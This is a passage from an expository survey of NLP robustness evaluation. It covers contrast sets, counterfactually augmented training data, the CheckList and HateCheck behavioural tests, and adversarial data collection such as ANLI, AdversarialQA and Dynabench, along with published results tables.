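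Filling all the gaps is impossible, so Gardner and colleagues examine small areas instead. They take one test example, the pivot, and write new examples close to it, mostly on the other side of the true boundary. If the model's line runs in the wrong place nearby, it will mislabel some of them. Formally, a contrast set C(x) is a sample from

{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε },

where x is the pivot, x′ a similar text, y′ its correct label, d a measure of distance and ε a small limit. Usually y′ differs from the label of x. No good formula exists for the distance between two texts, so in practice an expert judges what counts as a small change.

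A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every example in the set correctly. The published scores count the pivot as well:

contrast consistency = sets with every answer right / all sets.

As an invented example, suppose that experts write two edits for each of five reviews.

| Review | Original | First edit | Second edit | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
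| B | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| D | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| E | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The model scores 100% on the original reviews and 60% on the edits (six of ten), but its consistency is 40% (two of five). If the four errors had all been on edits of only two reviews, consistency would have been 60%. Consistency thus depends on how errors cluster and on how many edits each set contains, since a model has more chances to fail on a larger set.

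Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's makers write the edits, because they know best which abilities it should test. Crowd workers may not grasp this from brief instructions. Software can paraphrase a text, but a program usually couldn't reliably edit a text to change the correct answer unless it could already do the task. The editors should also work without seeing a model's answers, since otherwise they will start to tailor their edits to that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues accept checking a model's answers to a few trial edits, as long as this is kept separate from the real work.

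The editors' changes depend on the dataset. DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and its makers knew that crowd workers had written them in predictable ways. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. So the editors added reasoning steps, changed "shortest" to "longest", and altered dates to reverse the order of events. In an IMDb film review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "felt quite sick by the end" to "felt quite happy".

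For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. At that rate 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours, which Gardner and colleagues describe as about a week of one person's work. Three people spent about 16 hours writing and checking 947 examples for DROP, while IMDb took about 70 hours for 588 reviews. Sentences for testing grammatical parsers took 10 to 15 minutes each, because the editors had to find suitable sentences and redo the analysis.

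### How models and people did on contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading or near-leading model on each. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports or opposes a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
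| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | MTMSN, built on BERT Large | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about whom or what a passage refers to | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | Which word a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to | A parser using ELMo, a pretrained LSTM | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

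The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and accuracy for the rest. Comparing consistency across rows is risky because BoolQ has about five edits per set and IMDb only one. RoBERTa's errors on BoolQ must cluster strongly, since the model would have been consistent on only about 17% of sets if its errors had fallen at random across sets of equal size.

In more than a fifth of the IMDb pairs, BERT gave both reviews the same label even though an expert had reversed the opinion in one of them. Its two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, and 22.2% of the pairs contained at least one error, so hardly any pair can have contained two. Because the two reviews in a pair have opposite labels, a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same label.

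The parser had a similar fault. The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demand in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser's consistency was 17.3%, meaning it rarely got both versions of a sentence right. It seems to have decided what the phrase described from the words before it, ignoring the phrase itself.

Edited examples might be harder, a problem Calderon and colleagues raised about shifted test sets. To check, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their accuracy fell only slightly on IMDb, from 94.3% to 93.9%, and from 91.5% to 90.3% on PERSPECTRUM. On Quoref it fell by 6.8 points, nearly half the model's 15.1-point drop, so harder questions may explain part of that drop.

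In a sample of 100 edits to DROP, the model did best on questions with added reasoning steps, with an F1 of 67.5, although extra steps might be expected to make questions harder. It scored 47.3 where the editors had changed the order of events, which suggests that it had relied on the usual order. The paper did not report a human score for DROP.

A good score on a contrast set does not prove that a model has the intended ability. Gardner and colleagues concede that the sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near a pivot, but a model may succeed only because the editors did not try the edit that would have exposed an error. Ordinary test sets and challenge sets have the same limit. Gardner and colleagues also advise against training on contrast sets written in the same way, because a model could then learn the editors' habits.

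### Does training on edited examples help?

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes, then used the edited reviews for training. Gardner and colleagues later had experts edit many of the same reviews.

The method relies on the words that the workers don't change. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. If every review also has a version with the opposite sentiment and the same genre words, each of these words occurs equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

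| Training data | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 reviews, half of them edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Even without training on edited reviews, BERT classified them much more accurately than the LSTM did. Training on the mixed data improved both models' accuracy on these reviews, but this is a favourable test, since the same kind of worker made the training and test edits by following the same instructions. Results on text from other sources are more informative. Training BERT on the mixed data instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp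 reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

The benefit was narrower for NLI. On pairs whose premises workers had edited, BERT scored 64.6% after training on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, and 54.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary SNLI examples. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested RoBERTa on unedited MNLI examples and found that training on the same 8,300 examples worked no better than training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On Naik and colleagues' negation test, it worked worse than training on only the 1,700 examples the workers had started from.

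Huang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety is a likely reason. An edited example repeats most of its original, so the edited dataset contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Editing an example also reportedly costs about as much as writing a new one, so lower cost does not make up for the lost variety. Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about four minutes to revise an NLI sentence.

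Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem, which follows from the same cancellation that makes the method work. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x₂ be a feature that workers leave unedited, with average value μ₂ in original positive examples and −μ₂ in original negative ones. Each edited copy keeps x₂ but reverses y. Across originals and copies in equal numbers,

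E[y · x₂] = ½ μ₂ + ½ (−μ₂) = 0,

so x₂ no longer predicts the label. That is useful if x₂ is the word "horror". But the calculation is the same if x₂ is something that matters and that the workers happened not to change. For example, if they turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", a model learns to watch the verb and may miss a change from two children to three. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He proved that editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than not using edits at all.

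They found the same effect in RoBERTa. When the edits in its training examples only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new examples with inserted words but 55.0% on examples with changed negation, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary SNLI. But training on replaced phrases, a broad category, slightly improved accuracy on replaced single words. The edited NLI data also strengthened the shortcuts based on word overlap and negation, which fits Huang and colleagues' result on the negation test.

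If this explanation is right, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of training data fixed. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with larger changes than the crowd workers had made. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings worked better than adding the human edits.

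## What does a behavioural checklist find that accuracy hides?

Challenge sets usually target one suspected weakness, and contrast sets need experts to edit examples one at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a more general procedure, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It helps testers work through the basic skills a task requires and write many simple examples of each. Models with more than 90% accuracy on ordinary test sets failed some very simple CheckList tests almost every time.

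### From a list of skills to a failure rate

CheckList borrows a practice from software engineering, where testers often judge a program by its inputs and outputs without looking at its code. The tester starts with a list of capabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, synonyms and opposites, resistance to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. For each capability, the tester considers three types of test.

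| Test type | What the tester does | Example for sentiment | When the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple examples with known labels | "The food is not poor" | Its label is wrong |
| Invariance | Changes something that should not matter | Replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet | Its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect | Adds "You are lame" to a tweet | Its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 |

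Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare two of the model's own outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets about airlines.

The tester writes examples in bulk using templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Suppose the first slot can be "didn't" or "can't say I", the second "love" or "like", and the third "food", "flight" or "service". Software generates every combination, giving 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of them negative. If a system gets the six "didn't" sentences right but labels five of the six "can't say I" sentences positive, its failure rate is 5/12, or about 42%. A tester who had thought only of "didn't" would have found no failures. In the real test, Google's sentiment system failed 76.4% of the time.

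A language model can help fill the slots. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse them in other templates.

### Five sentiment systems

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on the film reviews in SST-2. The table gives failure rates in per cent, so lower is better.

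| Example or change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
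| One person's name replaces another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| One place name replaces another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| "The company is Australian" (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT and RoBERTa did better than the commercial systems on almost every test where the right answer was not neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising because the two research models were trained on film reviews, while the companies listed social media among the uses of their products and regularly improved them with customer feedback.

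Ordinary accuracy showed little sign of the negation failures. About 18% of SST-2's validation examples contain some form of negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. It may have done so well because real reviews containing "not" usually include other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template sentences lack.

### Duplicate questions and simple passages

The same two models, fine-tuned on GLUE's duplicate questions, reached 91.1% and 91.3% accuracy, higher than the human baseline.

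| Pair of questions | Duplicates? | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "…an accredited photographer?" | No | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| "How can I become more optimistic?" / "…less pessimistic?" | Yes | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "…before 10pm?" | No | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Life "before becoming an agent" / "after becoming an agent" | No | 100.0 | 0.0 |
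| "How can I become a person who is not biased?" / "…a biased person?" | No | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | No | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | No | 71.4 | 100.0 |

With two possible answers, guessing would fail half the time, so a failure rate near 100% points to a consistent wrong rule. On the Anna and Danielle questions, RoBERTa behaved as if two questions were duplicates whenever the names came in the same order. But it also labelled the Sean and Ethan questions as duplicates every time, so name order cannot be its only rule.

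Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a BERT Large model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD. Given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor", it always gave the wrong name when asked who was not an actor. Another template stated that one person was not a doctor and a second person was, then asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. For secretaries, it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The model's 67.5% failure rate for negation in a passage does not show this difference by gender.

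### Do testers find more with a checklist?

In the first of two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system. The team already tested the system on public and in-house benchmarks, including one for negation. The team thought of about 30 tests without seeing the researchers' own, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered problems the researchers had not considered, such as opinions inside hashtags ("#IHateYou") and complaints that depend on what a customer expects ("There was no AC"). The team found many bugs it had not known about. However, the study had no comparison group and the researchers helped write the code, so some of the benefit may have come from five hours of extra attention.

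In the second study, a controlled comparison, eighteen people with experience in language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test how well BERT detects duplicate questions. One third got no further guidance, one third got descriptions of the capabilities, and one third got the descriptions and the template tools. All eighteen participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

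| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

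### What a failure rate measures

BERT and RoBERTa's worst results on sentiment depend on how Ribeiro and colleagues scored them. SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, so neither model had seen a neutral example. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3, which meant that a model trained to choose between two labels had to be unsure to pass. BERT's 94.6% failure rate on sentences like "The company is Australian" is therefore weak evidence about its vocabulary, but it does show that BERT is unsuitable for text without opinions, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on tweets.

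The same rule makes other tests easier. "The food is not poor" may be positive or neutral, so a model that gives "positive" a probability of only 0.4 still passes. BERT's 84.8% failure rate on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is more serious, because the probability of "positive" had to fall to 1/3 or below. The missing neutral label also can't explain BERT's results on sentences like "I am a black woman". BERT always classified these as negative when the describing word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". The commercial systems classified them all as neutral.

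Invariance tests have a different limit. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that they check whether two outputs match, not whether either is correct. A system that labelled every tweet negative would pass all of them.

The number of examples can also mislead. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained the same models ten times with different random seeds. Scores on ordinary NLI test sets barely changed between runs, but scores on HANS differed by up to 4 points and scores on the numerical stress test by up to 10. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of its accuracy on N examples is then

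Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term shrinks as examples are added, but the second may not, because it measures how much examples tend to pass or fail together. Zhou and colleagues found that HANS examples from the same template often do. The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy on HANS was 1.51 points, but it would have been 0.10 with the first term alone.

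If every example has the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, N examples provide only as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 500 examples with a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. CheckList's templates also produce near-copies of one sentence, although Zhou and colleagues did not study CheckList. BERT's 100% and RoBERTa's 0% on "before becoming" and "after becoming" should therefore count as one observation about each model, which another training run might change. Several differently worded templates provide better evidence than hundreds of examples from one.

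A failure rate is also a poor predictor of how often a system will make mistakes in use. Ribeiro and colleagues selected the sentiment tests in their paper for high failure rates, and nobody knows how often customers write sentences like those in the templates.

### HateCheck: a checklist for content moderation

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech detection, where mistakes either leave people exposed to abuse or silence legitimate speech. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, in which people quote or refer to hateful text to condemn it.

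HateCheck has 29 tests, 18 of hateful text and 11 of harmless text that resembles it. Most examples come from templates that name one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each example. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the example and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 examples.

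The study tested two copies of BERT, one fine-tuned on about 25,000 tweets (A) and one on about 100,000 (B), and two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Correct label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
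| "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| "I love [group]" | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by their targets | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful examples | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless examples | Not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

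A score on one of these tests means little without the score on its opposite. SiftNinja does very well on non-hateful sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die" only because it flags almost nothing. Perspective catches hateful sentences such as "[Group] lives do not matter", but it flags nearly all the negated sentences, hateful or not. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. BERT A scored 63.2% and BERT B 60.2%, while a program that labelled everything hateful would score 68.8%.

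Because the templates use the same sentences for every group, they also show whether a model protects some groups less than others. BERT A was right on 34.9% of the examples about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. BERT B did worst on disabled people, at 37.1%. The two models share a design, so the difference probably comes from the tweets they were trained on. Röttger and colleagues suggested adding more counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negated hate to the training data.

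### Checklists for newer models

*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that other researchers have adapted CheckList to translation and clinical text, and that good templates are hard to design. HateCheck has had several successors. One of them, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

Counter-speech is still a problem for many newer systems. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly flagged 93.75% of HateCheck's counter-speech that quotes hate, Flan-T5 84.81% and Mistral 76.63%, averaged over different definitions of hate speech. BERT A had wrongly flagged 73.4% on the same test. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective.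 All the services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed too much indirect hate.

In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with help from local experts. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian without fine-tuning. Across models, threats and slurs were among the easiest tests. Counter-speech was the hardest, and negated hate was also difficult.

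In these tests, the model still outputs a label. Agents that use software tools and then report in free text need a different rule for what counts as a change. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents' final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had made identical tool calls. An invariance test that compared the wording would almost always fail, so the paper recommends comparing the tool calls. In the half of the test conditions where agents chose their tools most consistently, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half.

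## Do questions written to fool a model measure robustness?

A checklist covers only the weaknesses its testers think of. In adversarial data collection, crowd workers look for weaknesses by writing examples for a live model to answer, and they earn a bonus when it makes a mistake. The examples researchers gathered this way between 2019 and 2021 were hard for every model of the time. But a model's score on them depends partly on how closely its mistakes resemble those of the model the workers tried to fool, so they are an uneven measure of robustness.

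### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, in three rounds. An example from the second round shows the steps:

1. A worker receives a short passage, called the context, and a target label. This passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the target label was contradiction.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit the label: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
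3. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability of each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Here the model chose entailment, so the worker had succeeded.
4. Two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree. One chose contradiction and one neutral. The third chose contradiction, so the pair stayed in.
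5. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the examples collected so far along with older NLI data. Workers in the next round try to fool that model.

| Round | Model in use | Source of passages | Examples | Verified error rate | Average tries per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT Large | Wikipedia | 19,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa Large | Wikipedia | 47,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
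| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa Large | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 103,000 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The verified error rate is the share of examples that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed. They confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the second and third rounds. The rate rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%.

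Nie and colleagues interpret the falling rate at which workers fooled the model as a sign of stronger models, as long as the workers and passages stay comparable. But adversarial training can't explain the whole decline, because RoBERTa replaced BERT after the first round.

The rounds also differ in what they test. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours classifying 3,200 items. Numbers, dates or ages were crucial to 40.8% of items in the first round and 20.3% in the third. The share may have fallen because the models had learned from earlier rounds, so workers had to find other tricks. But the third round's news stories and fiction probably also contained fewer dates than Wikipedia biographies. The linguist disagreed with the official label on only 2% to 3% of items.

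### Why the first model scores zero

ANLI's training data includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, but its test sets contain only verified model errors. BERT, the model that workers tried to fool in the first round, therefore scores 0% on that round's test set. This score doesn't measure BERT's ability, since BERT labelled most of the workers' attempts correctly. RoBERTa, trained on the same data as BERT, scored 47.6% on this test set.

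In the later rounds, the workers tried to fool several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seeds, and the system picked one at random for each attempt. No single copy had to fail every test item, so the scores could rise above zero. The models still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the workers had found mistakes that copies of RoBERTa tend to share.

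A weaker model could therefore do better than RoBERTa. When Nie and colleagues trained both models only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8% on the second and third rounds, while RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored about four points higher.

Training on all three rounds and the older datasets raised RoBERTa's scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. But a version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so the passage added less than three points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues concluded that these test sets were extremely difficult. The hypothesis-only scores also show that ANLI, like SNLI, has annotation artifacts.

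### Questions written against three reading models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to reading comprehension. Its dataset, AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions written against each of BiDAF, BERT Large and RoBERTa Large, all trained on SQuAD. A worker wrote a question about a Wikipedia passage and marked the answer. If the word-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the worker's was above 40%, the question had failed to fool the model and the worker had to try again. Workers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

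Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with new random seeds to test how much the questions depended on one particular copy of the model. The original BERT had matched none of the marked answers exactly, but retrained copies matched 19.7% of them on the development set, so about a fifth of the "errors" were specific to one training run. The figure was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF.

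The choice of which model the questions were written to fool also affected which of two other models scored higher. The table gives the F1 of BERT and RoBERTa after training on SQuAD alone, averaged over ten runs.

| Questions written against | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 28.9 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa led on the first two parts but fell behind on the questions chosen to fool it. Those questions were somewhat harder for people too. Human F1 was 73.7 on them and 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF, even after the researchers had removed questions that none of three checkers could answer.

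### A test that changes as models improve

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, proposed permanently testing models on examples that people write to fool them. People write these examples on the Dynabench website, and when models improve, researchers start a new round with a stronger one. A fixed test such as GLUE can become useless within about a year, but each new round should be difficult. Kiela and colleagues also argued that a model's worst-case performance matters more than its average in critical systems, which would make the rate at which people can fool it a useful score in itself.

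At launch, the verified error rates were 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warned against comparing these rates because the models and interfaces differed. The NLI rate covers almost the same examples as ANLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported an overall rate of 9.52%, so the two papers must have counted differently.

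A changing test makes it difficult to compare a new model with an old one. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload the model itself, so the platform could run it on any dataset and measure its speed and memory use. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for other researchers to set up their own tasks.

Having people write questions to fool a model works best when each question has one right answer. Nie and colleagues were unsure how to apply the method to models that write text, and Kiela and colleagues suggested asking the person who wrote the question whether the output was good enough. Red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful answers from an assistant, later developed from this approach.

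### Does training on these examples help?

The first results were encouraging. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary NLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI data. Accuracy on ANLI's first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI hardly changed. Adding ANLI to the training data also raised RoBERTa's score on Naik and colleagues' numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%, though simple rules can solve much of that test. It made almost no difference on the negation test.

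Dynabench's hate speech model did well on HateCheck, a test that wasn't written to fool it. After four rounds it scored 94%, whereas the original BERT models had scored little more than 60%. But the model was first trained on 470,000 examples, and its trained annotators also wrote pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, as in contrast sets, so the result doesn't show how much the attempts to fool the model contributed.

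Separating that effect requires a control group. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a study with 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned these writers to fool BERT, fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Base pay was the same, but workers with a model to fool could double their pay through bonuses. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

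To keep the comparison fair, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets that matched in the number of questions per passage. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled the model, they put those two in the first set, two random questions from the same adversarial group in the second, and two from the group without a model in the third. For BERT, each set had 11,300 questions. They fine-tuned several models on each set, ten times per model.

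They then tested the models on AdversarialQA and on 12 datasets from the MRQA competition. The table shows averages of their published exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

| Training questions | RoBERTa, AdversarialQA | RoBERTa, 12 outside datasets | BERT, AdversarialQA | BERT, 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
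| Random sample of those meant to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| Written with no model present | 24.3 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 33.2 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT made RoBERTa much better at answering other adversarial questions than training on ordinary questions did. The advantage remained when the researchers added each set to 23,100 existing questions. RoBERTa then scored 6.2 to 9.3 points higher on the three parts of AdversarialQA with the adversarial set than with the ordinary one.

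Training on ordinary questions usually gave better results on the outside datasets. On nine of the 12, BERT scored significantly higher after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it, and on six the gap was more than ten points. The main exception was DROP, where training on questions that had fooled a model often helped. The workers who wrote DROP's questions also had to fool a model, BiDAF, so DROP is less of an outside test than the others.

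Most of the drop in performance came from keeping only the questions that had fooled the model. Training on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions lowered RoBERTa's score on the outside datasets by just 1.3 points and still gave it the full benefit on AdversarialQA. One likely reason is wrong answers in the training data. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a correct response from the model looks like an error, so selecting errors also selects workers' mistakes. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study, whereas checkers in ANLI's later rounds had rejected half of the apparent errors.

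The bonus also changed what workers asked about. Of 100 sampled questions meant to fool BERT, 18 needed reasoning about numbers, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary questions. Questions beginning with "who" or "when", which BERT probably answered well, became rarer. A model trained on the questions meant to fool BERT gets less practice with common kinds of questions.

### What changes after twenty rounds?

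The randomised study covered a single round. In principle, many rounds should produce more varied data, because workers have to find new tricks as the model learns the old ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this by collecting 20 rounds of NLI examples about only ten passages. With so few passages, a model could improve quickly between rounds.

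Researchers compared three groups of workers. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and at least three other workers checked each one. For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages without a model.

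Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth round, the model trained on the third group's examples scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary examples. People scored 93.2%. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, which was not used in the collection. It scored 85.8% with the third group's data and 83.1% with ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but spending the money on more ordinary examples would probably have achieved little, because the accuracy of models trained on them had levelled off.

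The adversarial examples were more varied and had fewer artifacts. A model given only the hypotheses labeled 75.4% of the ordinary examples correctly and 69.7% of those from the third group.

These results are consistent with the randomised study, because the final test used the same ten passages as the training data. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and part of MNLI, models trained on each of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. After twenty rounds, the model had learned more about those passages but was not noticeably better on other text.

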